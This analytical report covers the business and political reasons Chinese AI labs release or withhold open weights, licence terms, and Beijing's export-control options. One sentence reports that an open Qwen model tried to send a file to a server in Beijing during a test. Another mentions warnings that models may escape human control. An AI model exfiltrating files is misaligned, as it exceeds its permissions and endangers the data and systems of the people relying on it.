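A lab that publishes its weights lets other companies sell its model. 钛媒体 wrote in September 2026 that once the weights are out, the revenue goes to whoever owns the servers that run them. Chinese labs publish anyway, for reasons that depend on how each one makes money, but several now hold something back.

### Startups that need customers abroad

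Price wars in China, where Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax compete, have cut the price of a million tokens from several yuan to a few tenths of a yuan. Customers abroad may pay several times as much, but none of the three startups has a worldwide cloud business to reach them with. Zhang Youyu, a researcher at Peking University, told 李 that open weights are how a company without a global cloud gets into the market.

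Some foreign customers want the weights themselves. Cynthia Zhang of the venture capital firm FutureX Capital argues in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* that the larger a company is, the less willing it is to build on someone else's model. Her examples are Harvey, a legal AI startup, and Genspark, an agent platform, which are both developing their own models from Chinese open ones.

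Foreign customers brought in 60.8% of MiniMax's $116.6 million revenue in the first half of 2026, according to its accounts. In September, Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic model that it had commissioned from MiniMax. The model is a version of M3 with further training on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. MiniMax could have taken that contract without publishing M3, so the deal is better evidence that it needs foreign customers than that it needs to publish its weights.

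Z.ai earns most of its revenue from its own API, and its results suggest that publishing its weights doesn't ruin that business. It released GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, which sets no commercial conditions. It also raised its API prices three times in 2026, but token use on its platform still grew more than fortyfold between January and the end of August. By then the platform's annualised revenue was about $1.6 billion, or roughly $133 million a month, which is about as much as the whole company earned in the first half of the year. Demand for AI agents was growing everywhere, so the open weights may have contributed only part of this growth.

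Z.ai also benefits financially from its reputation. In February 2026 it offered an unnamed model on OpenRouter, and its share price rose by more than 38% on the day it revealed that the model was GLM-5. In August it offered GLM-5.3-Flash unnamed and free for six days, attracting more than 500,000 users. Z.ai served all of them on Chinese chips, so it was probably less short of inference capacity than Moonshot was that summer.

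Moonshot lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3 in July, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026), and publishing the weights let other companies serve the rest. By September more than ten outside hosts offered K3, and several ran it on chips they had bought.

The drawback of publishing weights is that a host can keep all the revenue. Fireworks AI, a US company that runs Chinese open models for large customers, earns more than $1 billion a year at its current rate, according to Cynthia Zhang. Moonshot's annualized revenue passed $300 million in mid-June. Fireworks also hosts other labs' models, but the comparison helps explain why Moonshot began asking for a share. In August it was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from K3, according to three unnamed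 people cited by 钛媒体. One difficulty was that a big customer's cloud contract covers many products, so it is hard to work out how much of the money is for Kimi.

### Firms with other sources of money

Alibaba sells computing power, so a popular open model can bring it customers who need servers to run it. Qwen's download page for the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 also advertises Alibaba's API as the easier option. The page lists what the paid version, Qwen3.8-Max, adds: image input, built-in tools, quick answers without a reasoning stage, and a default limit of a million tokens per prompt, about four times the free version's.

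The cloud business also gives Alibaba a reason to keep its weights private, because Amazon or Microsoft can rent out servers to run an open Qwen model just as easily as Alibaba can. The newsletter AI Central links Alibaba's closed releases of spring 2026 to its target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, which would require that revenue to grow more than 40% a year.

Alibaba has since changed course twice. In August it released Qwen3.8, the first Max-class model anyone could download. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights but said smaller versions would follow soon, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Its steadier policy is to give away small models, which attract developers, and charge for the best version of the largest one.

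DeepSeek's motive has been mainly research. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, its founder Liang Wenfeng described open source as more of a cultural choice than a commercial one. He said that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage. In keeping with this view, DeepSeek has published its methods as well as its weights. *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* (Park, 2026) reports that it released V4-Flash-0731 under the MIT licence on 31 July 2026. At the time of the interview, Liang's hedge fund was funding DeepSeek. The company has since taken billions of dollars from outside investors and is preparing to list its shares, so commercial pressure is growing, though Liang still has the votes to resist it.

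Xiaomi makes its money from phones, appliances and cars, so it gives up little by publishing a model, and a good one may help it hire engineers and sell devices. However, it could also stop publishing without much damage to its main business.

ByteDance has the least to gain from publishing its weights. People who use its chatbot Doubao want an app and never use the weights directly, so an open release would mostly help its competitors. In January 2025, the same week DeepSeek published R1, ByteDance launched Doubao 1.5 Pro only as a service. It does publish smaller models, such as the 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS in August 2025. Park cites a Financial Times report from August 2026 that ByteDance was training a model with 10 trillion parameters, more than three times the size of Kimi K3. If ByteDance treats it like its earlier flagships, it won't publish the weights.

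### Five ways to hold back

Holding back can mean anything from a two-week wait to permanent secrecy. The table starts with the mildest form.

| Form | Example | What the public could download |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying the weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched 23 October 2026 | The full weights, from 4 November |
| Limiting commercial use by licence | Kimi K3, July 2026 | The full weights |
| Publishing a reduced version | Qwen3.8, August 2026 | A text-only version |
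| Keeping the largest model closed | Qwen4-Max, 16 November 2026 | Nothing at launch; Alibaba promised smaller versions |
| Releasing no version of the model | Doubao 1.5 Pro, January 2025 | Nothing |

Delaying the weights gives a lab a short monopoly on its model while interest is highest. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its apps and API at once and promised the weights within 12 days, according to Kimi's launch post. In July, it had waited 11 days to release the weights of Kimi K3. Tencent launched its flagship Hy4 on 4 November and said it would release the weights "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026). They appeared 16 days after the launch, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

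These waits make little difference to the open frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out, and Moonshot's delay accounted for 12 of those days. The greater risk is that a lab promising weights "soon" can wait for months without announcing that it has changed its policy.

A reduced version is harder to measure because it has nearly the same name as the full one. Someone who downloads Qwen3.8 gets the model's writing and coding skills but can't give it images. Alibaba's published test scores are for Qwen3.8-Max, the paid version, so they may overstate what the free download can do with images or with Alibaba's tools.

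### What two licences require

Some Chinese labs have begun to use licences to charge for models they publish, though they still earn most of their money from their own APIs. Moonshot tightened its terms within a year. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large products display the model's name, but the K3 licence also requires some companies to sign a separate agreement (Willison, 2026). The table compares Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 with MiniMax's terms for M3.

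| | Kimi K3 | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Free use | Any purpose, including modification and sale, subject to the conditions below | Non-commercial purposes |
| Who needs permission | A company that runs a model-as-a-service business, or has an affiliate that does, if their combined revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 consecutive months | A company whose products or services using M3 earn more than $20 million a year |
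| What smaller commercial users must do | Nothing extra | Send MiniMax a one-time notice by email |
| Credit | "Kimi K3" in the interface of any commercial product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | "Built with MiniMax M3" on a related website, interface, blog post, about page or documentation, for all commercial use |
| Exemptions | Internal use, and use through Moonshot's own products or certified hosts | None for commercial use |
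| Banned uses | None listed, but users must obey the law | Military purposes, illegal content, harm to minors, harmful disinformation and discrimination |

Both licences also require anyone who passes on the model to include the copyright and permission notices.

Moonshot defines "model as a service" as giving outsiders access to the model, for example through an API, with meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. It excludes finished products that use Kimi for particular features. It also excludes services that only forward requests to a model hosted elsewhere.

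Both licences set a $20 million annual revenue threshold, but Moonshot counts a company's entire revenue, while MiniMax counts only revenue from M3 products. A cloud company that earns $30 million a year and wants to add both models to its API therefore needs Moonshot's agreement before it earns anything from Kimi K3. For M3, it only has to email MiniMax and display the credit until its M3 products earn more than $20 million a year. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls Moonshot's threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

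Alibaba set a higher revenue limit for its largest open model. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, companies that offer Qwen3.8 as a service or as an AI work assistant need a separate licence if their total revenue exceeds $50 million over 12 months. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

None of these terms limits who can obtain the weights. Anyone can download Kimi K3 from Hugging Face without proving that they will comply. Its stricter licence didn't keep people away. By the start of September it had 2.78 million downloads in about five weeks, or roughly 77,000 a day. GLM-5.3-Flash, a much smaller model with no commercial restrictions, had 441,000 in its first week, or about 63,000 a day.

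A licence restrains companies that have something to lose in court. Amazon won't sell Kimi K3 without an agreement, because Moonshot could easily find out and sue. A criminal group that runs the model on rented servers can ignore the terms, and Moonshot would probably never know. For a government worried about dangerous abilities, a model under a restrictive licence is therefore as available to such a group as one under the MIT licence.

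The terms matter more to ordinary users, because most of them can use a model as large as Kimi K3 only through a host. If Moonshot refused to sign agreements with hosts, those users would lose access even though the weights were still public.

### The pull of an open rival

A lab that closes its models while a strong rival stays open gives customers a reason to leave. They can run the rival's model themselves or choose among several hosts, whose competition keeps the price low. The closed lab can keep these customers only if its model is clearly better or comes with something else they want.

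Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, is the best-known example. Its chief executive, Robin Li, argued throughout 2024 that closed models were more powerful and made better business sense. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and on 14 February Baidu announced that it would open its next generation of models, ERNIE 4.5. A few days later, Li told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much opening the best models helps people adopt them. On 30 June Baidu released ten ERNIE 4.5 models under Apache 2.0.

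Baidu's reversal was only partial. It had opened one generation of models because of competition, but in November 2025 it launched its next flagship, ERNIE 5.0, as a closed model, much as Interconnects had suspected that summer. The open release hadn't made Baidu one of the leading open labs, so it may have concluded that it had little to lose by closing again.

MiniMax faced the same pressure over its licence terms. Its M2.7 licence allowed commercial use only with prior written authorisation (MiniMax, 2026). After users complained, the M3 licence let small businesses use the model commercially with just a notice and a credit. One commenter on Hugging Face thanked the company for working with its lawyers to produce a "vastly improved, community-friendly license". Developers who disliked the M2.7 terms could have used DeepSeek or GLM models instead, so MiniMax had good reason to relax them.

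Alibaba's behaviour in 2026 is mixed evidence on whether firms open their weights in response to rivals. It said on 21 July that it would open Qwen3.8, five days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 with a promise of open weights, which looks like a response. But it released Qwen4-Max without open weights only 12 days after Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. Qwen4-Max was not clearly better than its rivals. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that in Alibaba's own charts, the model scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 67.2 for Kimi. It beat Claude Opus 5.5 on another coding test, by 75.7 to 74.2.

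Alibaba probably thinks it can keep Qwen4-Max's weights private, even though the model doesn't lead on every test, because it has other ways to attract customers. It sells the model through its own cloud and office apps for a fairly low $4.50 per million output tokens, and its small open models keep developers familiar with Qwen. It is too early to tell whether customers will leave for Kimi.

The incentive to publish weights is weakest for a company like ByteDance, whose users come for an app. It also weakens as models grow, because fewer customers can run the largest ones themselves and the rest must pay a host whether or not the weights are open. A lab with plenty of chips needs outside hosts less than Moonshot did in July.

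A lab's incentive to publish its weights depends most on what the other labs do. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all kept their next flagships closed, Alibaba would lose few customers by doing the same, so each lab that closes makes it easier for the next to follow. But the last strong lab to stay open would attract the customers who insist on having weights. That would be valuable to a startup with no cloud business of its own, provided it could get those customers to pay.

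### Safety as a reason to withhold

At least two of the six leading labs have signed a promise that could oblige them to withhold a model. Z.ai joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax signed later. Signatories agree to set a limit on the severe risk they would tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below that limit. The promise is voluntary and each company sets its own limit, so a lab could comply and still publish nearly everything. But a strict reading would restrict open models more than closed ones, because anyone who downloads the weights can train away the safeguards that kept the risk low.

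Chinese labs have responded to safety worries mostly by changing what their models learn. Tencent limited Hy4's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" material to make the model less useful for attacks, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). It then published the weights. Tencent's AI chief expects AI-designed bioweapons but doesn't think closing models is the answer, according to a Decoder article cited in Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026).

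Qwen4-Max is the most ambiguous case. Alibaba removed training data meant to improve attack skills and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It did so after the Canadian AI company Cohere reported in October that an open Qwen model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Safety may have played a part in Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights. But Alibaba also withheld the weights of every Max model before Qwen3.8, and the money it can earn from an exclusive model is enough to explain the choice.

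Moonshot came closest to withholding a model for safety, and it published figures. It said it had cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking data so as not to extend what freely available models could do. Constantin reports the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved | Weights public |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | Yes |
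| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | No |

Moonshot therefore had a version that was better at hacking than any open model in the comparison, but it published a weaker one. The released model was only modestly weaker, solving about nine tenths as many tasks as the version Moonshot kept and more than twice as many as Kimi K3. DeepSeek's model, which anyone could download, was slightly better at hacking than the one Moonshot released.

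## How the Chinese government could restrict releases

The Chinese state could probably stop all six leading labs from publishing their weights, which no investor can do. All six have their headquarters in China, where the same ministries regulate them. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means".

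### The tools

The table lists the main ways in which the state could act, starting with the most direct legal one.

| Tool | Who controls it | Legal basis | Past use | Can it stop a release of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control of technology | Commerce and Science ministries | Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology trade | Battery technology, July 2025 | Yes |
| Registration of AI services | Internet regulator | Rules on generative AI, 2023 | Public chatbots in China | Not directly |
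| National security law | Security agencies and courts | National Security Law, 2015 | None known for AI models | Only if the state has already forbidden the release |
| Travel limits on staff | Border authorities | Exit and entry law | Leading AI staff at private companies | No |
| Control of foreign deals | State planning agency and Commerce Ministry | Rules on security review of foreign investment | Meta's purchase of Manus, April 2026 | No, but it can keep a lab from moving abroad |
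| Informal instruction | Any ministry or regulator | None needed | Meetings with AI companies, summer 2026 | Yes |

Chinese regulations treat a transfer of technology from China to another country as an export, whether through trade, investment or cooperation, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. A government catalogue lists the banned and restricted technologies. Companies may not export a banned technology, and they need a licence to export a restricted one. They can export any other technology without a licence but must register the contract.

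The two ministries can revise the catalogue without a new law. In July 2025 they added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, takes this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in that field. A closer precedent is the revision of August 2020, which added recommendation algorithms while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to include the app's algorithm in a sale.

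The 2023 rules on generative AI require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The rules don't cover models not offered to the public in China, so they don't prevent a lab from publishing weights for foreigners. But they give the internet regulator influence over any lab that also runs a chatbot in China.

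The National Security Law is broad, but it is poorly suited to restricting open releases. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that in summer 2026 officials discussed using the law to punish the leak or theft of AI technology. A lab that publishes its own weights is neither leaking nor stealing them, unless the state has told it to keep them private. In that case, the law could deter an employee from leaking them.

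Travel limits and deal controls make it harder for a lab to escape the other restrictions by leaving the country, though they don't apply to the model files themselves. The Straits Times has reported that China extended travel curbs to leading AI staff at private firms. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders that had already moved abroad. In July the authorities were still investigating whether Manus had broken export-control law, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. A lab that moved to Singapore to keep publishing weights could expect the same treatment.

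Officials could informally tell a lab not to release a model's weights, which needs no legal basis and may leave no public record. This works best on a lab that needs official approval for something else, as Moonshot does for its Hong Kong listing.

### The meetings of summer 2026

In June and early July 2026, the Commerce Ministry led meetings with AI companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also took part. Reuters cited three unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies present included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Straits Times carried the Reuters report on 8 July.

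Two of the three people said the proposed limits covered both closed models and more open ones. Two said officials were still discussing the scope and that the limits might apply only to future models. Limits on open weights could hardly apply to earlier models, since nobody can recall those already released. Only one person mentioned the national security law, and that person also said officials had brought up new restrictions on who may fund AI startups. The two government bodies and the three companies did not answer Reuters' questions.

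According to two of the sources, officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to exploit flaws in Chinese software. This fear could lead them to keep a Chinese equivalent away from foreign attackers, but also to help Chinese labs build one quickly. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, had publicly called for a Chinese Mythos.

Reuters couldn't find out how the restrictions would work, but it pointed to a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts that an official journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. The experts proposed three tiers. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a simple notice. More advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay off public download sites or remain inside China. This was advice from scholars, not a government plan, though its appearance in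 a court journal suggests that officials took it seriously.

Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a 21 July Financial Times report that the ministry was consulting chip companies as well as AI labs. Companies told regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and limit the use of their technology abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

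The talks did not stop the participants from publishing weights. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8 on 13 August, five weeks after the Reuters story. The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). ByteDance kept its flagships closed, as it had before the meetings.

### The October draft

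On 16 October 2026 the Commerce and Science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the export catalogue. The public had until 15 November to comment. The Commerce Ministry's Announcement No. 48 (2026) immediately required companies to register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force.

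The duty applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The company must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. These requirements suit a contract between two firms better than an open release, which has no single recipient and no price.

The draft would place only light controls on open releases. The ministry's spokesperson said in an accompanying statement that companies releasing AI technology as open source would automatically receive a licence and could publish almost as soon as they had reported the release. The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

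Chinese companies could also keep selling foreigners access to restricted models through APIs and apps. Installing such a model on a foreign customer's computers would count as an export, but a Chinese company could also get an automatic licence to run the model on its own cloud abroad. By contrast, the US order of June 2026 cut foreigners off from a service whose weights had never left the developer's control. If Beijing later withdrew the automatic licence for open releases, foreigners could still pay to use new Chinese models but could no longer download them. Labs with plenty of chips might gain API customers as a result.

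The main public source for the draft's thresholds is a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises the post. The catalogue would cover a large model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, it has more than 2 trillion parameters, or its abilities rank in the global top ten.

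Size is the clearest of the three tests. Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Kimi describes as a 3-trillion-class model, are above the threshold. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with 1.0 trillion, are below it.

The computing threshold is the same as in the abandoned US diffusion rule, and Chinese models are probably well below it. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on as much text as Z.ai used for GLM-5, the rule of thumb for training gives:

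6 × 104 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is less than a fifth of the threshold. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of text to reach it.

The top-ten test could cover smaller models, but the result depends on which ranking officials use, and a new version of the same index can change the rankings. A lab couldn't be sure in advance whether its model would qualify, yet the ministry expects exporters to judge for themselves whether they need to register.

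Other parts of the draft apply regardless of model size. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of models trained on China's most sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. It would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws.

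The cyber entries could become the most important ones for open weights. A strong general model can find software flaws and write code to exploit them even if its developer didn't build it to. If officials placed such a model under the restricted entry, the lab could still get an automatic licence to publish it, but if they placed it under the ban, the lab presumably couldn't publish it at all. Officials could therefore use the existing wording to stop a frontier-class release without changing the rule that favours open source.

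The next table compares the draft with the roundtable's proposal.

| Kind of technology | Legal roundtable, May 2026 | Draft catalogue, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Simple filing | No control |
| Advanced | Security review | Automatic licence for an open release |
| Most sensitive | No public release, or use only in China | Export ban, but only for certain data, uses and cyber tools |

The draft is milder than the proposal in every row. Above all, it doesn't ban releasing a model just because it is one of the most capable.

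### What has happened under the draft

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, and Yuyuan Tantian announced on 22 October that both could publish models openly and license them abroad. MiniMax's registration covers some of its recent and forthcoming models, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). An AI startup founder told the outlet that companies had previously guessed at the legal limits and avoided some foreign business to be safe. A clear procedure could therefore lead smaller firms to release more models.

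State-linked media presented the two registrations as proof that the government had not turned against openness. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) relays Yuyuan Tantian's view that the catalogue mainly sets boundaries, and that the ministry gave more detail on what it would leave alone than on what it would control.

Moonshot was not one of the two companies in the announcement. According to TechNode, it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after registration became compulsory. Moonshot may have registered without publicity or decided that it didn't need to register. Either way, officials let Moonshot release the world's strongest open-weight model, which also exceeded their proposed size threshold.

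For now, the draft makes open releases easier to plan and gives no sign of blocking them. It also creates a regular procedure, which Beijing lacked before October, for labs to report certain releases to the ministry in advance. Once the catalogue is final, the ministries could tighten the rules by removing one exemption. Labs that already report their releases would find it hard to claim the change didn't apply to them.

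### Support for openness and warnings about control

Xi Jinping, China's leader, spoke in favour of open source on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual event he had never attended before. The speech came nine days after the Reuters story appeared in The Straits Times. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes it as part of a diplomatic campaign. At the conference, China launched a World AI Cooperation Organisation and promised to treat AI as an "international public good". The organisation is meant to appeal mainly to developing countries. A ban on new open releases would weaken that appeal, because cheap models that these countries can run themselves are among the most useful things China can offer them.

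Webster disagrees with the many commentators who took Xi's speech as a final decision for open weights. The second of the four views on AI that Xi presented was a call to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he also asked for better measures against loss of control. Webster traces the pairing of development and security to a speech Xi gave in 2014, and finds it again in the 2023 rules on generative AI. The phrase about open source dates from a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed, so its use in the speech is weak evidence of a new commitment.

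On 3 November, China's planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, which would presumably include its release. An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

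On 27 November, three weeks after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, People's Daily praised the model and the spread of Chinese open models abroad. It said these models let developing countries get frontier abilities at low cost, and quoted a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who called open source the foundation of inclusive AI. The newspaper would probably not have praised the release if the leadership regarded it as a mistake.

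Officials can praise the models that labs have already released and still prepare to stop a more dangerous one, so these statements contradict one another less than they seem to. The government's actions are better evidence here than speeches, and between July and November it allowed every publicly known major open release.

### Whether Beijing will use its power

Webster infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, because Beijing could have stopped it. The benefits of open models include bringing Chinese technology into companies around the world, putting pressure on US labs' prices, and helping startups that lack the chips to serve every user.

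Webster considers two fears that could change officials' minds. The first is that dissidents could use open models to organise against the Party. He thinks this is unlikely to cause a crackdown, because the state already monitors the platforms that reach large numbers of Chinese people, and the best models need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. The second is that attackers could use open models against Chinese computer systems. He considers this entirely possible but argues that it hadn't changed officials' minds by August. He cites a US and British government assessment that rated recent Chinese models' hacking abilities as significantly behind.

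The second explanation has become less convincing since he wrote. In Moonshot's own hacking test, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. If Beijing tolerated releases because the models were weak at hacking, a jump this large should have worried officials, but Moonshot still released the weights. Moonshot's decision to cut the model's hacking data may have reassured them. *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, drew attention to that decision. But DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash did even better on the same test, and DeepSeek was one of the two companies whose registration state-linked media celebrated.

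Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) in July that as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Mythos, China may decide, as the US did, that they are too dangerous to release. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, argues that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models improve. It adds that officials may misjudge a model because nobody can measure dangerous abilities reliably, and that an open model passing a poorly chosen threshold spreads worldwide.

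Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, was surprised in July that Beijing would allow the release of a model as capable as Kimi K3, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*. Moonshot then uploaded the weights a day ahead of schedule. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, but Ball's surprise shows that an informed observer can easily overestimate Beijing's caution.

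*Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in The Strategist on an Australian think tank's website, makes a less sweeping forecast. It notes that open source has long had both supporters and opponents in China's AI industry, and that the government officially encouraged it in 2021. Meinhardt and colleagues were more cautious, concluding in December 2025 that state support had played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open models but was not guaranteed to continue.

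The evidence fits Webster's account best, because the October draft both protects open releases and creates a way to stop them. A general ban looks unlikely while the best open models remain behind the best closed ones and bring China influence abroad. The most plausible trigger for restrictions is a serious attack on Chinese systems that investigators trace to a Chinese open model. The government could then issue informal instructions within days and adjust the catalogue afterwards.

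### Pressure on only a few firms

Beijing could also restrict just ByteDance, Alibaba and Z.ai, the three firms that Reuters named. ByteDance has no open flagship, so the public would lose new weights from the other two. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and MiniMax, four of the six labs near the top of the open rankings in 2026, could still release theirs. The strongest open-weight model would still be Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek's best model scores as high as Z.ai's.

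As a rough test, suppose the three firms had published no new weights after 8 July and the other labs had carried on as before. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 would have stayed private, but the best open score would have been the same throughout the months since the meetings, because neither model was ever the sole leader among open models.

The effect of restricting a lab's releases depends on timing. In mid-June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the clear leader among open models. If Beijing had blocked its release, the best open model would have been noticeably weaker until Kimi K3 came out about six weeks later. Restricting Alibaba would affect users more than it would affect the best score among open models, because Alibaba's small models have far more downloads than any other Chinese lab's.

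The four remaining labs would be no harder for the government to pressure than the first three. Moonshot and DeepSeek plan to list their shares, which gives officials influence over them. Moonshot also gets part of its computing supply through Alibaba, one of the first three. MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, so a threat to its export rights would be serious. DeepSeek and MiniMax have also registered with the Commerce Ministry, which has an established channel to both as a result. Xiaomi depends on regulators for its phone and car businesses, which matter more to it than its models.

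The other labs might hold back releases before officials contact them. If Z.ai suddenly cancelled a release after a meeting at the ministry, Moonshot's managers would probably hear about it and could postpone their own to avoid trouble. If officials pressured three firms, the others would keep releasing frontier-class open weights only if officials told them they could. Officials might do so if they wanted to keep China's strongest models at home while one or two approved labs kept supplying weaker ones to friendly countries.

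## What would be lost if one lab, several labs or all of them stopped

If Moonshot stopped publishing weights tomorrow, everyone who has Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have it. The loss would begin when Moonshot finished a better model and kept it private. How much was lost would depend on how good the best open model from other labs was by then, and how soon one of them released one as good as Moonshot's.

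### Measuring the loss

The open frontier is the highest score among released models. The loss from a lab's withdrawal is that score minus the best score among the other labs' released models:

loss = best score with the lab − best score without it

If several labs withdraw, the loss is calculated by the same subtraction, with all of them removed. Only the leader's withdrawal lowers the top score by itself, but the losses don't simply add up. With scores of 60, 58 and 40, losing only the leader lowers the top score by two points and losing only the runner-up doesn't change it, yet losing both lowers it by 20. A lab that never leads can therefore still be valuable as a backup.

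Delay is the time from the leader's release until another lab releases a model that is at least as good. Suppose the best open model scores 46 and a lab keeps private a new model that scores 55. After one month, a rival publishes a model that scores 50, and after four months it publishes another that scores 55. The loss is nine points for the first month, five points for the next three, and zero after that, and the delay is four months.

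Both measures use models that labs have already released, so removing Kimi K3.1 Pro from a ranking can only estimate how far ahead Moonshot's next model might be. The estimate is poor if the ranking is about to change, as it often did in 2026.

Other developers can also keep improving a model after its maker stops. Moonshot gained 11 index points by training Kimi K3 further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro. The new model also did better on Agent Arena, a website that compares models using signals from people's work sessions, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. It did 5.1% better than the average model there, compared with 0.9% for Kimi K3, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. An outside company would probably gain less, because it would have to train without Moonshot's data, on hardware that can hold at least 1.4 terabytes of weights.

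### December 2025

The Stanford brief by Meinhardt and colleagues has a table of the 25 open-weight models that users liked best on 4 December 2025. The scores are Elo ratings, which come from chess and depend on who wins each comparison. If one model is rated d points above another, the formula for its expected share of wins is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The next table shows how often users would prefer the leader, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 (1442 points), to the best model left after each withdrawal.

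| Labs that stop | Best remaining model | Loss | Leader's expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1438 | 4 | 50.6% |
| Z.ai and Moonshot | Mistral Large 3, 1429 | 13 | 51.9% |
| All Chinese labs | Mistral Large 3, 1429 | 13 | 51.9% |
| All Chinese labs and Mistral | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 1368 | 74 | 60.5% |

Hardly any users would have noticed a loss of four points, or even 13. But if all the Chinese labs had stopped, the loss would have been small only because of one French model, from Mistral. Without it, the loss would have been almost six times as large.

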